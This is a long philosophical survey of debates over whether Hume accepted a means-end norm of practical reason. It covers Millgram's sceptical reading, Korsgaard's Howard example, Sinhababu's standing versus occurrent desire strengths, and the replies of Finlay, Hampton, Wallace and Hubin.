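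The evidence isn't very strong. Radcliffe (2025), in *Introduction*, warns against arguments from silence about Hume's later works. Hume left out a great deal, and he may have thought that some of it distracted from his main purpose or didn't suit the new style. Millgram anticipates part of this objection, replying that Hume can't just have been avoiding hard material, because the first appendix to the *Enquiry* contains arguments as radical as anything in the *Treatise*. This rules out difficulty as the reason for the omissions, but not the other explanations.

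The date of the Appendix is also a problem for Millgram. It came out in 1740 with Book 3, where Hume repeats the argument from representation and promises to make it "still more conclusive". If that argument depended on vivacity being the only difference among ideas of the same thing, Hume removed its support in the same volume that restated it. He may have written the Appendix last and missed the connection, but it is at least as likely that he thought the argument didn't need that support.

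Millgram's sceptical reading doesn't depend on the explanation based on vivacity. His earlier Harvard dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), also traced Hume's arguments to his views about mental content, but described them as arguments for instrumentalism. A theory of content can explain why Hume believed his premises, but what follows from them depends on the arguments themselves.

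If Millgram is right about the source of the premises, though, modern instrumentalists can't use Hume's arguments. Philosophers have thoroughly rejected the picture theory, and they now usually say that a desire has a content that a sentence could express, such as *that I have a persimmon*. Reasoning could at least apply to such a state. So instrumentalists who appeal to Hume misread him and also rely on arguments whose foundations they don't accept. A modern sceptic can't use those arguments either, and would have to find some other reason for thinking that desires aren't subject to reason.

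### Whether Humean passions have objects

Hume claims that anger has no more reference to another object than thirst does, which has annoyed even sympathetic readers. People are angry *at* someone, and Hume often mentions the objects of passions in Book 2 of the *Treatise*. He says that the object of pride is oneself, and that the object of love and hatred is another person. Qu, in *The Simple Duality*, quotes Terence Penelhum calling the passage "wildly implausible", Robert Fogelin calling it a "disaster", and Annette Baier calling it "one very silly paragraph".

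If the paragraph is a lapse, as Baier concludes, we need not attribute the doctrine to Hume. Millgram answers that Hume repeats the argument almost word for word 43 pages later, which would be unusual for a lapse.

Other critics accept the paragraph but deny that Hume meant anything so drastic. Elizabeth Radcliffe, in *Hume, Passion, and Action*, tries to make sense of the description of passions as "original existences", and rejects the charge that Hume thought emotions have no objects. According to Qu, a passion can be directed at something without being a *copy* of it, and Hume says only that passions aren't copies. Others, including Rachel Cohon, Don Garrett and Amy Schmitter, say that a passion gets its object from an idea that accompanies it. On this view, my anger is at John because it is connected with my idea of John.

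These criticisms damage the sceptical reading less than one might expect. As Qu points out, Hume needs only the premise that passions aren't copies to conclude that they can't contradict truth and reason. Millgram's reconstruction would still work if its opening premise were "Passions do not copy anything". The critics target his further claim that passions have no content at all. Even on this point he is closer to Garrett than he seems, because he agrees that Hume links passions to ideas that have objects, and insists only that the link is causal.

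Qu thinks the link must be tighter. He cites Hume's statements that it is "absolutely impossible" for pride to have any object except oneself, and that turning our view on ourselves is "essential to pride". Millgram points to Hume's remark that a natural instinct determines what our passions are about (T 286), which suggests that we could have been built differently. He also mentions the familiar restlessness of someone who searches the kitchen cupboards, wanting something but unable to say what. No belief seems to lack an object in this way.

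Qu has the stronger argument about pride, but pride doesn't tell us much about the desire for a persimmon. Pride is always about oneself, so its object could be built in, whereas only experience attached the desire for a persimmon to persimmons. Even if that desire did have its object built in, and we could ask whether wanting the fruit fits with not wanting to get up, Hume still couldn't call a bad fit unreasonable. He confines reason to truth and falsehood, and fitting badly together doesn't make two desires false.

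### Sturgeon, charity and bleak mornings

Millgram has to explain why so many people read Hume as an instrumentalist if the sceptical doctrine is in plain view. His main answer is that they have noticed the passages but thought it uncharitable to take them at face value. His example is a paper by Nicholas Sturgeon that was circulating unpublished at the time. Sturgeon finds three models of practical reasoning in the *Treatise* and calls the sceptical one Hume's strict and philosophical account. He judges it "not worth taking seriously" and adds, out of respect for Hume's intellect, "I find it hard to believe that he took it seriously either."

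Millgram objects to this kind of charity. Interpreters who try to make a philosopher's views come out true will use their own opinions to decide what is true, so they will tend to filter out the views they find most alien, which are often the ones they could have learned most from. He also thinks that scepticism about practical reasoning deserves attention for its own sake, as the "null hypothesis" that any theory of practical reason has to beat. He says that anyone who has never had "bleak mornings" on which all reasoning about what to do seemed like empty posturing is either very lucky or too complacent.

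Millgram's rule is also a kind of charity, since it assumes that Hume argued validly. It is a better kind because we can check whether a conclusion follows without first deciding whether we like it. Sturgeon could fairly answer that crediting Hume with valid arguments is not very charitable if no opponent would grant their premises. That is why Millgram wants the vivacity story, which would give Hume a reason to believe those premises. Yet even if the story is wrong, Sturgeon has to explain why Hume, when he spoke strictly, called it "improper" to describe actions as unreasonable, since people don't normally call a way of speaking improper if they think it is correct.

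Millgram attributes to Hume both scepticism about practical *reasoning* and the further view that nothing could count as a reason for doing anything, so someone who ignores the means to her ends can dismiss criticism. Dorsey picks out the remark about bleak mornings as the place where Millgram slides from what the *faculty* of reason can judge to whether there are any reasons for action at all. Millgram could reply that a state without content can't be a reason for anything, but that reply relies on the disputed account of the passions and assumes that reasons for action would have to be passions. The fact that the persimmon is on top of the refrigerator isn't a passion, and many people would call it a reason to look there.

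## Korsgaard's argument that Hume's agents cannot break the means-end rule

Korsgaard reaches the sceptical reading through Hume's account of what it is to have an end, while Millgram reaches it through Hume's account of reason. If a person's ends are whatever he acts to bring about, he can't have an end and neglect it, so no one could ever break a rule against neglecting one's ends.

### People who see the means and do not move

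In "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), Korsgaard at first took Hume to hold the familiar view that desire sets our ends and reason finds the means. The "skepticism" in the title is doubt about how far reason could direct human action. Someone can have that doubt and still agree that reason requires us to take the means to our ends.

Russell explains that Korsgaard's 1986 paper separates doubt about whether reason can give us any substantive guidance from doubt about whether it could move us to follow that guidance. Korsgaard wants to show that the second doubt has no independent force. People who press it tend to assume that if a supposed reason doesn't move someone, it isn't a reason for them. Korsgaard replies that reasons only have to be capable of moving people insofar as they are rational, and nobody is rational all the time.

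The reply is hard to resist in the case of means, because even Hume's followers think we have reasons to take the means to our ends. Suppose a man wants to keep his job and knows he will lose it unless he answers a letter by noon. He is so depressed that he watches the clock pass twelve without answering. We would naturally say that he wanted the job and knew what he had to do to keep it, but his depression prevented him from doing it, as Korsgaard thinks rage and grief also can. On Korsgaard's account, Hume has to say instead that the man did not want the job, or that he wanted something else more.

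Russell objects that Korsgaard explains why reason sometimes fails to move people but not how it moves a rational person. Similarly, dampness can explain why a flame doesn't light something flammable, but not how flames light dry things. This is a fair complaint about reasons that are supposed to move us without any desire. It doesn't affect the man with the letter, whose desire supplies the motive.

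In 1986 Korsgaard complained that Hume had overlooked a kind of irrationality. By June 1994 this complaint had become an argument that Hume held no means-end norm. Radcliffe (1997), in *Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument*, traces the argument to a paper that Korsgaard read at a Hume conference in Rome, ten months before Hampton's and Millgram's papers came out. In it, Korsgaard asked whether Hume believes in "the hypothetical imperative", Kant's term for commands that apply to us because of an end we have. Korsgaard later worked the paper into *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*.

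### The argument of 1997

With its steps numbered, the argument runs as follows:

1. A principle is a norm for people only if they could fail to comply with it.
2. For Hume, a person's end is whatever he wants most.
3. For Hume, what a person wants most is whatever his conduct shows him to be pursuing.
4. So, for Hume, nobody can have an end and fail to pursue it.
5. So, for Hume, "take the means to your ends" is not a norm.

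Korsgaard's argument needs its third premise to say that conduct *settles* what a person wants most, not just that it is good evidence of it. If conduct were only evidence, we could be wrong to doubt a colleague who says she longs to learn Welsh but never opens the book. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, compares this premise to the economic doctrine of revealed preference, on which preferring one thing to another just is choosing it, or being disposed to choose it. Amartya Sen observed that people who fit this definition can hardly help maximising their own utility, unless they choose inconsistently. Hubin thinks that even this exception disappears. He imagines Arnold at a spa, who pays a dollar to sit in the jacuzzi, another to move to the sauna, another to swim, and another to get back into the jacuzzi. We don't accuse Arnold of inconsistency, because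 we assume that he wanted some time in each. If conduct settles preference, we can explain away anyone's apparent inconsistency in the same way.

Hume's agents can still make mistakes, like the driver who stays on 95 North. But to break the means-end rule, someone would have to go wrong by her own standards, for instance by wanting a martini, knowing how to mix it, having no stronger wish to do anything else, and not mixing it. Korsgaard thinks Hume can't describe such a person.

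In *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), a lecture that makes a parallel argument against the rule of maximising one's own satisfaction, Korsgaard explains why a norm has to be breakable. Suppose "you ought to see a dentist about that tooth" means only that you would be moved to go if you understood that your happiness depended on it. Then the "ought" makes a prediction, as it does when we say that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. If the prediction fails, something unexpected has happened, but nobody has ignored a requirement. Korsgaard adds that we might also be able to predict that people will cry and stamp their feet when we criticise them, and we wouldn't conclude that reason requires them to.

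Hubin thinks the first premise needs repair. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks, but the shocks were fake. A volunteer who refused to press the button because he would not harm an innocent person was following a norm he could not have broken on that occasion, since the button harmed nobody. Hubin suggests that a rule is disqualified if its content is set by what people are going to do anyway. This repair does not help Hume, because if my conduct fixes what my end is, it also fixes what the rule tells me to do. Like the commands of Saint-Exupéry's king, the rule then only tells me to do what I will do anyway.

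### Howard and the needles

Korsgaard's example is Howard, who is in his thirties and will not live past fifty unless he has a course of injections now. He refuses because injections horrify him. Korsgaard stipulates that this horror is his only reason. Howard has not miscalculated, he doesn't secretly want to die young, and without the horror he would have the treatment. He admits that escaping the needles is a smaller good than many more happy years, so in refusing he chooses what Hume calls his "acknowledg'd lesser good".

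If Korsgaard's second and third premises are right, Hume must say that avoiding injections is Howard's end, because that is what Howard acts to bring about. Refusing the treatment is an effective means to that end. Howard therefore complies with the means-end rule, and so would anyone else, whatever they did.

Howard is certainly imprudent, since he gives up a greater good for a lesser one, but it isn't obvious that he has broken a rule about *means*. Prudence is a norm about which ends to put first, and someone could reject it and keep the means-end norm. Howard breaks the means-end norm only if he intends to live past fifty, rather than merely wishing he could, and Korsgaard's stipulations don't settle whether he does. He may have sadly given up on old age, in which case he is like the person who would love a BMW but won't do the work to pay for one.

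Suppose Howard also pays into a pension every month and plans a walking tour for the year he turns sixty. He now seems to intend to live that long, but he still refuses the injections he believes are necessary. This is a clear case of instrumental incoherence. It also challenges the third premise, because paying into a pension is conduct too. Howard's behaviour over the year indicates an intention to grow old, which his behaviour at the clinic contradicts. To reach Korsgaard's conclusion, Hume would have to let the behaviour at the clinic determine what Howard intends, at least while he is there.

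A false belief might explain Howard's refusal. Perhaps the sight of the needle briefly convinces him that the doctors have exaggerated. In *The Myth of Egoism* Korsgaard accepts that such things happen, as when an addict tells himself that just this once the drug will do him no harm. But she thinks that people who treat such beliefs as the cause have the order wrong. In her view, the addiction first makes the addict act irrationally, and he then looks for a belief that would make his action seem sensible, much as people who have dozed off for a moment find it hard to admit it. This is plausible for many addicts, and for many people in Howard's position. It can't show that the belief never comes first, but Korsgaard needs only some cases in which it doesn't.

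### Sinhababu's two measures of desire

Korsgaard considers two ways in which Hume might separate a person's ends from what he actually pursues. He could say that a person's ends are what he has *reason* to want, but that would allow reason to judge ends. Or he could say that Howard "really wants" a long life and only wants to avoid needles at the moment. Korsgaard replies that Hume would then have to add that Howard *ought* to pursue what he really wants, and that this goes beyond a rule about means. (Korsgaard also argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the means-end norm can't stand alone, without norms about ends.)

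Sinhababu takes the second way out on behalf of modern Humeans. Many of them hold one theory about what people do and another about what it is rational to do, and both theories use the idea of expected desire satisfaction. To work this out for an action, we take each outcome it might have, ask how far that outcome would satisfy the person's desires, and weight the answer by how likely the person thinks the outcome is. If people always do what maximises this quantity, and rationality consists in maximising the same quantity, nobody can act irrationally. Sinhababu's solution is to measure desires differently in the two theories:

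- People do whatever maximises expected desire satisfaction, when we weight each desire by the motivational force it has at the moment of action.
- It is rational to do whatever maximises expected desire satisfaction, when we weight each desire by its standing strength.

Standing strength, which Sinhababu calls "dispositional", is the kind we attribute to the desires of people who are asleep. A sleeping smoker can want to quit more than he wants to smoke. This explains why he avoids smoky bars, and it stays true even if he would light up in one. Sinhababu argues that we need standing strengths to explain ordinary behaviour. News of how to meet an old friend would move him more than news of how to get chewing gum, and news of how to get Styrofoam would not move him at all. These differences persist as his thoughts change.

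The two measures differ because seeing or vividly imagining something increases the force of our desire for it. Here Sinhababu borrows from Hume, who says that a good causes a violent passion when it is near and only a calm one when it is remote. This applies to Howard because the needles are in the next room while his sixties are thirty years away.

The numbers below are illustrative, as is the assumption that vividness multiplies the strength of a desire. Suppose Howard is certain that the injections would work and that he will die young without them.

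| What Howard wants | Standing strength | Effect of vividness at the clinic | Force at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long life | 10 | × 1 | 10 |
| To avoid needles | 4 | × 3 | 12 |

Having the injections outweighs refusing them by 10 to 4 in standing strength, so it is rational for Howard to have them. But refusing outweighs having them by 12 to 10 in force at the clinic, so he refuses. He therefore acts irrationally without any false beliefs. The theory also explains how he could sincerely make the appointment a month earlier, when he had only seen the needles mentioned on a form.

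If vividness had only doubled the aversion, its force would have been 8, and Howard would have gone through with the treatment, terrified. Sinhababu allows for this, because a calm desire can be stronger than a violent one. If Howard had thought the injections had only a 30 per cent chance of working, the expected satisfaction by standing strength would have been 3 for having them and 4 for refusing, so refusing would have been rational. If his standing aversion to needles had been 11, refusing would have been rational even if the cure were certain. Korsgaard tells us only that Howard *judges* a long life to be the greater good, and someone could judge this without wanting it more. On Sinhababu's theory, Howard's refusal is irrational only if we add that he does want it more.

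Unequal vividness is Sinhababu's main example, but he thinks there may be others. Depression may prevent someone from acting on her strongest standing desire, which would cover the man with the letter.

Korsgaard objected that this solution gives authority to desires that failed to produce the action and withholds it from those that succeeded. Sinhababu agrees that it does, and asks why a Humean shouldn't accept that. He thinks the objection is a problem only for Humeans who rely on what the philosopher Mark Schroeder calls the Classical Argument, which says that having a reason requires being motivated, being motivated requires a desire, and so having a reason requires a desire. If we extend this to rationality, an action is rational only when the person is *most* motivated to do it, and rational action becomes whatever people do. Sinhababu advises Humeans to drop the argument and defend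 their theory of rationality by showing that it fits our intuitions. For example, it explains why some reasons apply to everybody and others only to some people. Hubin is more dismissive of Korsgaard's objection. He thinks that saying a person ought to pursue what he really wants only repeats what modern Humeans have been saying all along.

### Hume's formula or a Humean's

Sinhababu's theory of what people do is recognisably close to Hume's, but the theory of what it is rational to do is not. Sinhababu presents both as inspired by Hume, not as Hume's own. With the numbers above, Howard admits that he prefers something worth 4 to him over something worth 10. Hume says on T 416 that just this sort of preference is not contrary to reason.

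The formula also differs from a means-end norm because it weighs all of a person's ends against one another, while a means-end norm leaves him free to drop any end he likes. If Howard decided at the clinic that he no longer intended to live past fifty, he would satisfy the means-end norm at once, but by Sinhababu's formula he would still be irrational until his standing desires changed.

Hume could not easily accept Sinhababu's new defence of the formula either, since it relies on our intuition that people like Howard are irrational. He would say that a violent passion has defeated Howard's love of life, which is a calm passion, and that we mistake this for a defeat of reason.

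Sinhababu's reply weakens Korsgaard's third premise, because it uses mostly Hume's own ideas to describe someone who wants one thing more on the whole but does another. It doesn't show that Hume held a norm of instrumental rationality.

### Finlay's argument that nobody can break the norm

Finlay agrees with Korsgaard that a norm must be breakable and that Hume's agents couldn't break the means-end rule. But he thinks Kant's agents and everyone else couldn't break it either, because of what it is to intend an end. He concludes that reason contains no means-end norm.

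Humeans have a reason to want this to be true. A means-end norm seems to apply to people whatever they desire, so rationalists, who believe that some requirements of reason don't depend on desire, can cite it as an example. A Humean who accepts one such norm seems to have no principled reason to reject others, including moral ones.

Finlay sets two tests for any version of the norm. It must be reasonable to expect people to comply with it, and it must be possible for them to violate it. He argues that some versions pass one test and some pass the other, but none passes both. If the norm tells me to take whatever means are in fact necessary to my end, I could easily violate it, but often because I didn't know what those means were, and then it wouldn't be reasonable to expect me to take them. If the norm instead covers only the means I *believe* necessary, and I can comply by giving up the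 end, it seems reasonable to expect me to comply, but Finlay argues that I couldn't fail to.

Finlay's example is looking for a kitten. If I intend to spot it, I already intend, under that vague description, to do whatever is necessary to spot it. Suppose I believe that I must turn on the light. As long as I believe this, my efforts to do whatever is necessary will be efforts to get the light on. Finlay holds that intending something is having one's deliberation track it in this way. My intention to do what is necessary is therefore already an intention to turn on the light, and there is no further intention for me to neglect.

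A reviewer of the book containing Finlay's chapter doubts that what an intention tracks is enough to fix its content. The reviewer also objects that, even if it is enough, my intention to spot the kitten will track the light switch only if I have combined that intention with my belief about the light. Combining them is the same as drawing the inference that the norm demands. If I haven't drawn it, I intend to spot the kitten and have the belief about the light, but I don't intend to turn the light on. That may be irrational, but the argument doesn't show that it's impossible.

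This seems right, and a comparison with belief supports it. Korsgaard points out in *The Myth of Egoism* that someone could believe P, believe that if P then Q, and believe Q without ever noticing that the three are connected. Similarly, the woman in the chair might have her intention about the persimmon and her belief about the refrigerator without connecting them. If she sat there for a week with both constantly in mind, we would start to wonder whether she intended to have the persimmon at all, so Finlay may be right about long and glaring failures. But a norm only has to be possible to violate, and a lapse of ten minutes would be enough to violate this one.

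Finlay replaces the general norm with a desire-based account, on which each desire for an end creates its own requirement to pursue the means. If I want a persimmon, that desire requires me to get up, and no further principle is needed. Finlay finds much the same view in Hume, for whom, he says, reason at most *discovers* requirements that arise from our desires and the way the world is. Howard would presumably be under two requirements, one from his desire to live and one from his horror of needles, and he would break one of them whatever he did. On this account there is still an "ought" about means, but it comes from desire rather than reason. This fits Hume's statement on T 414 that reason directs an impulse without producing it. Hume could have used Finlay's answer, but that passage doesn't mention requirements, so we don't know that he held it.

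### Whether Hume reads ends off conduct

Korsgaard's argument depends most heavily on the third premise, that conduct is the criterion of what a person wants most. Without it, Howard can want a long life more than anything else and still walk out of the clinic. Hume never states this premise, and Korsgaard says only that conduct "appears to be" his criterion.

Hubin doubts that Hume thought whatever we do reveals our ends. He cites Hume's remark about choosing insufficient means, which would make no sense on that view. A driver who takes 95 North to get to Memphis still has Memphis as his end, even though the road doesn't go there. The crudest version of the premise, that conduct alone reveals a person's ends, therefore fails. A slightly better version is that conduct *together with beliefs* reveals them. This gives the right answer about the driver, since we can infer his destination from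 where he thinks the road goes. Korsgaard could adopt this version and still conclude that Hume's agents cannot break the means-end rule, because the driver has done nothing wrong given his beliefs.

Hubin has an example that would be a bigger problem for Korsgaard's argument. Amelia keeps trying to build a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother, although she knows that it is hopeless and that the effort is making her lose everything else she cares about. Hubin describes her in Hume's words, as someone who chooses means insufficient for her end. But Hume's remark covers only people who, like the driver, are wrong about causes and effects, and Amelia isn't wrong about them.

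Korsgaard's reading has some textual support in a passage that Finlay discusses in *Motivation to the Means*. Hume explains there how the love of gain restrains itself once people see that they will gain more by leaving one another's possessions alone. He says that this change of direction "must necessarily take place upon the least reflection" (T 492). Finlay takes Hume to deny that someone could have this desire, see the means, and not be motivated towards them. Finlay defends a similar view about desires in general, on which wanting a soda already involves being motivated to put coins in the machine. If he is right, there couldn't be a being like the one Korsgaard imagined in 1986, who works out the means to her ends and is not moved at all.

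But the passage supports less than Korsgaard needs. Hume is discussing one unusually powerful passion, and "upon the least reflection" allows for people who don't reflect. More importantly, someone can be motivated towards a means without taking it. Howard can feel pulled towards the clinic but more strongly pulled away from it. Korsgaard has to show that Hume's agents always *take* what they believe to be the means, and Hume's account of calm and violent passions counts against this if a calm passion can supply an end. Love of life is one of Hume's calm passions, which we know mainly by their effects. Howard's pension looks like one of those effects, and he still has it when he sees the needle.

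Korsgaard could reach much the same conclusion without relying on the third premise. For Korsgaard, as for Kant, willing an end is more than desiring it. It means setting oneself to bring the end about, which is why neglecting the means is a fault. Korsgaard remarks in a note to *The Myth of Egoism* that Hume has no theory of volition. He defines the will as the impression we feel when we knowingly begin some new movement of the body or mind (T 399), and by then we are already acting. Before Howard acts, he has, on Hume's theory, a love of life and a horror of needles that compete, but no commitment to living past fifty that he could fail to honour. Hume does write of a "design'd end", so he had the everyday idea of a settled purpose, but he doesn't use it in his theory of action.

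Korsgaard's own theory has a similar difficulty. If willing an end is determining oneself to take the means, then someone who doesn't take them isn't willing the end, and so hasn't broken the rule. Korsgaard answers that a person can will something partially and badly. A speaker who breaks a rule of English grammar is still recognisably trying to speak English, which is why the rule applies to her. Hume could borrow this answer and say that Howard, with his pension and his walking tour, is still recognisably aiming at old age when he leaves the clinic. This answer is consistent with the *Treatise*, so the text doesn't commit Hume to the view that nobody can break the means-end rule. But he would still need a reason to count Howard's departure as a failure of reason, and he says at T 458 that actions can be neither contrary nor conformable to reason.

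## Whether a rule about means needs an authority Hume rejects

Even if Hume's agents can neglect the means to their ends, Hume must still explain why they ought not to. Jean Hampton argued that any explanation would commit him to a kind of authority he rejects. She made the argument in the 1995 *Hume Studies* article and returned to its theme in *The Authority of Reason* (1998), which Richard Healey edited after her death.

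### Hampton's argument

*Instrumental Reasons* (1998), a chapter of Hampton's book, explains why instrumentalism is considered modest. Many philosophers and social scientists think that a scientific view of the world has no room for ends that reason compels us to pursue. Science describes no such ends, and no one has found a faculty that could detect them. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called such ends "queer". A rule about means looks harmless by comparison, because it seems to need only a desire, a belief and a causal connection. Mackie wrote that when we say "if you want X, do Y", the ought depends on the desire.

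Hampton thought that this appearance was misleading. Her argument about Hume goes roughly like this:

1. If there is a means-end norm, it applies to people whatever they happen to desire.
2. So no desire gives the norm its authority, which must be the same kind of authority that people claim for moral requirements.
3. Hume denies that anything has authority of this kind.
4. So Hume has no means-end norm.

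The woman in the chair has to get up only because she wants the persimmon, and if she stopped wanting it, she could stay where she is. This makes the opening premise sound wrong, but her desire only settles *which* means the norm requires. It doesn't explain why wanting something should put anyone under a requirement at all. Similarly, I have to feed your cat only because I promised to, but my promise isn't what makes promises binding. Finlay tries to do without the general norm by arguing that each desire creates its own requirement, but Hampton could still ask what gives desires that power.

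Persu (2023), in *Instrumentelle Rationalität und Skeptizismus*, describes in detail how Hampton applies this to Hume. Hampton grants that Hume lets us use reason as a kind of calculator in pursuing our ends, but she argues that he leaves out the command. "If you want the persimmon, get up" becomes "getting up is the only way to have the persimmon", which is theoretical knowledge. Learning it may cause a woman who wants the persimmon to want to get up, but if it doesn't, that knowledge gives no grounds for condemning her. Hampton allows that Hume could still call her imprudent. But people can be imprudent while taking excellent means to a short-term goal, and in any case "calling someone imprudent is not calling her mistaken". Hampton thinks a charge of irrationality has to be a charge of making a mistake.

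The best evidence that Hume rejects this kind of authority is in T 3.1.1, where he attacks the view that right and wrong consist in eternal relations that oblige every rational being, including God. He answers that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it" (T 465). He says that to prove these relations bind every rational mind, his opponents would have to show that the relations must influence every well-disposed mind, however much such minds differ in other ways. He thinks nobody can show this, because the connection between the relation and the will would be causal, and we know causal connections only from experience.

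The argument works just as well if we replace "virtue" with "the means". However obvious it is to the woman that she must get up to have the persimmon, knowing this is different from conforming her will to it. But Hume didn't make the substitution himself. Hampton has shown what he should have said about means, given what he said about morals, but he may not have noticed that his argument also rules out a norm about means. His statement on T 458 that actions can't be reasonable or unreasonable is better evidence that he accepted this result.

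Hampton believed in objective authority, and her book criticizes people who reject it in ethics but still appeal to instrumental reasons. If she is right, Hume was more consistent than most of his followers.

### The comparison with deduction

Mintoff (1998), in *Defending Instrumental Reason*, replies that means-end norms are no more mysterious than the norms of deductive reasoning. If I believe that the library closes on Sundays and that today is Sunday, I shouldn't keep both beliefs while refusing to conclude that the library is closed. Few people think that admitting this commits them to anything queer. Mintoff also responds to Hampton's claim that we could explain how means-end norms move people only in the same non-natural way as the force of moral norms. Mintoff answers that we can explain in entirely natural terms how norms of deduction move people to draw conclusions, and that a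 similar explanation will cover means-end norms.

This is a good answer to someone who finds means-end norms peculiar but deduction ordinary. It is less effective against Hampton, who also denied that science can do without objective authority. She could accept the comparison and say that logic has such authority too. If so, the complaint that moral requirements are queer loses most of its force. Mintoff, who wants to keep moral norms separate from the others, could reply that logic and the means-end norm require only that our attitudes fit together, while morality requires particular acts. But this difference in what the norms require does not answer Hampton's question about where their authority comes from.

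The comparison doesn't give Hume a means-end norm either. As Smith pointed out, someone who believes the premises but fails to draw the conclusion need not believe anything false. If Hume can't fault this person by his criterion of truth and falsehood, we can't use the comparison to show that he can fault the woman in the chair.

### Whether the norm can stand alone

Korsgaard makes a stronger claim than Hampton. She argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the means-end norm "cannot stand alone", because nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless other norms direct us to adopt certain ends. Someone could agree with Hampton that a means-end norm would have the same kind of authority as a moral one and still think that only the means-end norm has it, but Korsgaard's argument rules this out.

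Hubin sets out the difficulty as a clash between three claims that an instrumentalist seems to accept:

- Practical reason endorses things only as means to someone's ends.
- Ends can't pass on reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
- Reason can't assess ends in themselves.

Together, these claims imply that practical reason endorses nothing. The instrumentalist could avoid this conclusion by adding that people ought to pursue their ends, but that would mean accepting another kind of norm, one that is not about means.

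Warren Quinn, another critic of instrumentalism, illustrated the problem with a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. Quinn couldn't see how this disposition gives the man any reason to turn on a radio, even one he could reach without effort. Hubin agrees, but replies that Humeans don't think an end is just a disposition to act. People are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings, for example, without valuing sleep there. Hubin suspects, though, that Quinn would not be satisfied even if the man also regretted missing radios and had a warm feeling whenever one came on, because we could still wonder whether any of this gives him a reason to turn on radios.

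How convincing this is depends on the sort of norm. If the norm concerns reasons that pass from ends to means, Korsgaard's point is hard to avoid. If the norm forbids a combination of attitudes, it isn't obvious that ends need any justification. A madman who intends to start a nuclear war, but won't press the button he believes necessary, is incoherent even if there is no reason to start the war. Korsgaard has to explain why incoherence should be a fault only in people who at least think their ends are worth having, and her explanation comes from a theory of what it is to will an end.

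### Willing an end one sees no good in

Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within his power, so far as reason governs his actions. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, explains how Korsgaard develops this. On her view, a person can stand back from her desires and choose which to act on. In choosing, she accepts a principle about what gives her reason to act, and so endorses her end as worth bringing about. This commits her to bringing it about, including taking whatever means she believes necessary. If she neglects those means, she falls short of a standard she accepted in choosing.

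This account locates the norm's authority in the person who chooses, so we needn't look for a queer fact outside her. In *How We Can Be Free* (2025), Korsgaard argues that Kant himself was mistaken about what makes rules for means binding, and that his contrast between these rules and the moral law rests on this mistake. He wondered how the moral law could motivate us, but had no such worry about rules for means, because he thought they draw on motives we already have.

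An obvious difficulty is that some people seem to choose ends without thinking them good. Korsgaard discusses a "heroic existentialist" who does this on principle. She argues that even he has to treat his choice as giving him a reason. Otherwise, when he is tired or tempted, he can tell himself only that he wanted this yesterday. So he too accepts a norm about ends, namely that he should pursue the ones he has chosen.

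Wallace doesn't think people need even this much. He imagines resolving, in a spiteful mood, to burn all his roommate's books. He can carry them out to the yard and throw them on the fire without believing that this is a good thing to do, or that resolving to do it has made it any better. If he hesitates, he can tell himself that he has resolved to burn them. This isn't a justification, but Wallace sees no reason why people couldn't carry out an intention they can't justify to themselves.

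Another of Wallace's examples is someone who decides, against his better judgment, to buy a bottle of rum at midnight. The nearest shop is closed and the next has sold out, but he keeps going until he finds the one place in town that has a bottle. Wallace calls this kind of skill cleverness. If the man were just as determined to have the rum and knew which shop was open, but never left his sofa, he would seem incoherent in exactly the same way as the woman in the chair. But he never thought the rum was worth having, so we can't explain why his incoherence is a fault by saying that he endorsed the end.

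Korsgaard has said that weak-willed people make an exception of the moment. Wallace replies that this is ambiguous. If a weak-willed person judges that it's all right to give in just this once, he is no longer acting against his judgment. If he knowingly breaks a principle he still accepts, he has chosen something without endorsing it, which Korsgaard needs to deny is possible. Wallace adds that choice differs from belief here. "It's raining, but I don't believe it" is a paradox, while "I really ought to work, but I'm going to watch television" is an ordinary remark.

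He concedes that Korsgaard's account suits long-term plans. If I think I ought to spend next Saturday reading admissions files, I can hardly intend now to stay home and watch the game, since I would be hoping not to act on that intention. Even the book-burner will probably stop if he gets interested in some football on television. But the means-end norm is broader than a norm that covers only projects we believe in, because it applies to the rum as well as the admissions files.

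Wallace therefore keeps Korsgaard's idea of commitment and drops the endorsement. In his view, the norm has wide scope, so the man can satisfy it either by going to the shop or by giving up on the rum. His intention doesn't give him a reason to go. If intentions did create reasons, we could create them far too easily. Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, imagines someone with no reason to drink a glass of petrol who adopts the bizarre intention of filling his stomach with any old liquid. It would be absurd if that intention gave him a reason to drink the petrol.

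If Wallace is right that a means-end norm doesn't need support from norms about ends, Korsgaard's claim that it can't stand alone doesn't prevent us from finding one in Hume. But Wallace thinks the norm applies only to ends that people have chosen, because it isn't irrational to want something very much and not pursue it. He also thinks that beliefs and desires alone can't explain choice, and that we must credit people with a further capacity to determine what they will do. Hume's theory has no place for such a capacity, so it leaves nothing for Wallace's version of the norm to apply to.

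The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal that would suit Hume's idea of reason better, on which intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Suppose that the woman in the chair believes that she will have the persimmon, that she will have it only if she intends to get up, and that she doesn't intend to get up. These beliefs can't all be true, so Hume could say that something about her is contrary to reason. But he would be criticising her beliefs, as he does with the driver on 95 North, and nothing in his account of the passions implies that she believes she will have the persimmon.

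### Hubin's appeal to the law

Hubin replies to Korsgaard that ends can give us reasons to take the means even if there are no reasons for the ends. He supports this with a comparison to legal positivism, which holds that law is entirely a human product. A parking regulation is valid because a council made it under a statute, the statute is valid because a legislature passed it under a constitution, and so on until we reach some basic rule. Positivists then have to explain what makes the basic rule valid. Hans Kelsen said that we presuppose its validity. Hubin borrows Bertrand Russell's jibe about "the advantages of theft over honest toil" to object that this assumes what positivists need to explain.

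He prefers H. L. A. Hart's answer that the basic rule is neither valid nor invalid. The rule sets the test for validity within a particular legal system, and it has this role because people in that society accept it. Asking whether the basic rule is itself valid is like asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is the correct length.

Hubin thinks that a person's ultimate ends play the same part as Hart's basic rule. They are brute facts about her, neither rational nor irrational in themselves. When we call an action rationally advisable for her, we mean only that it stands in the right relation to these facts.

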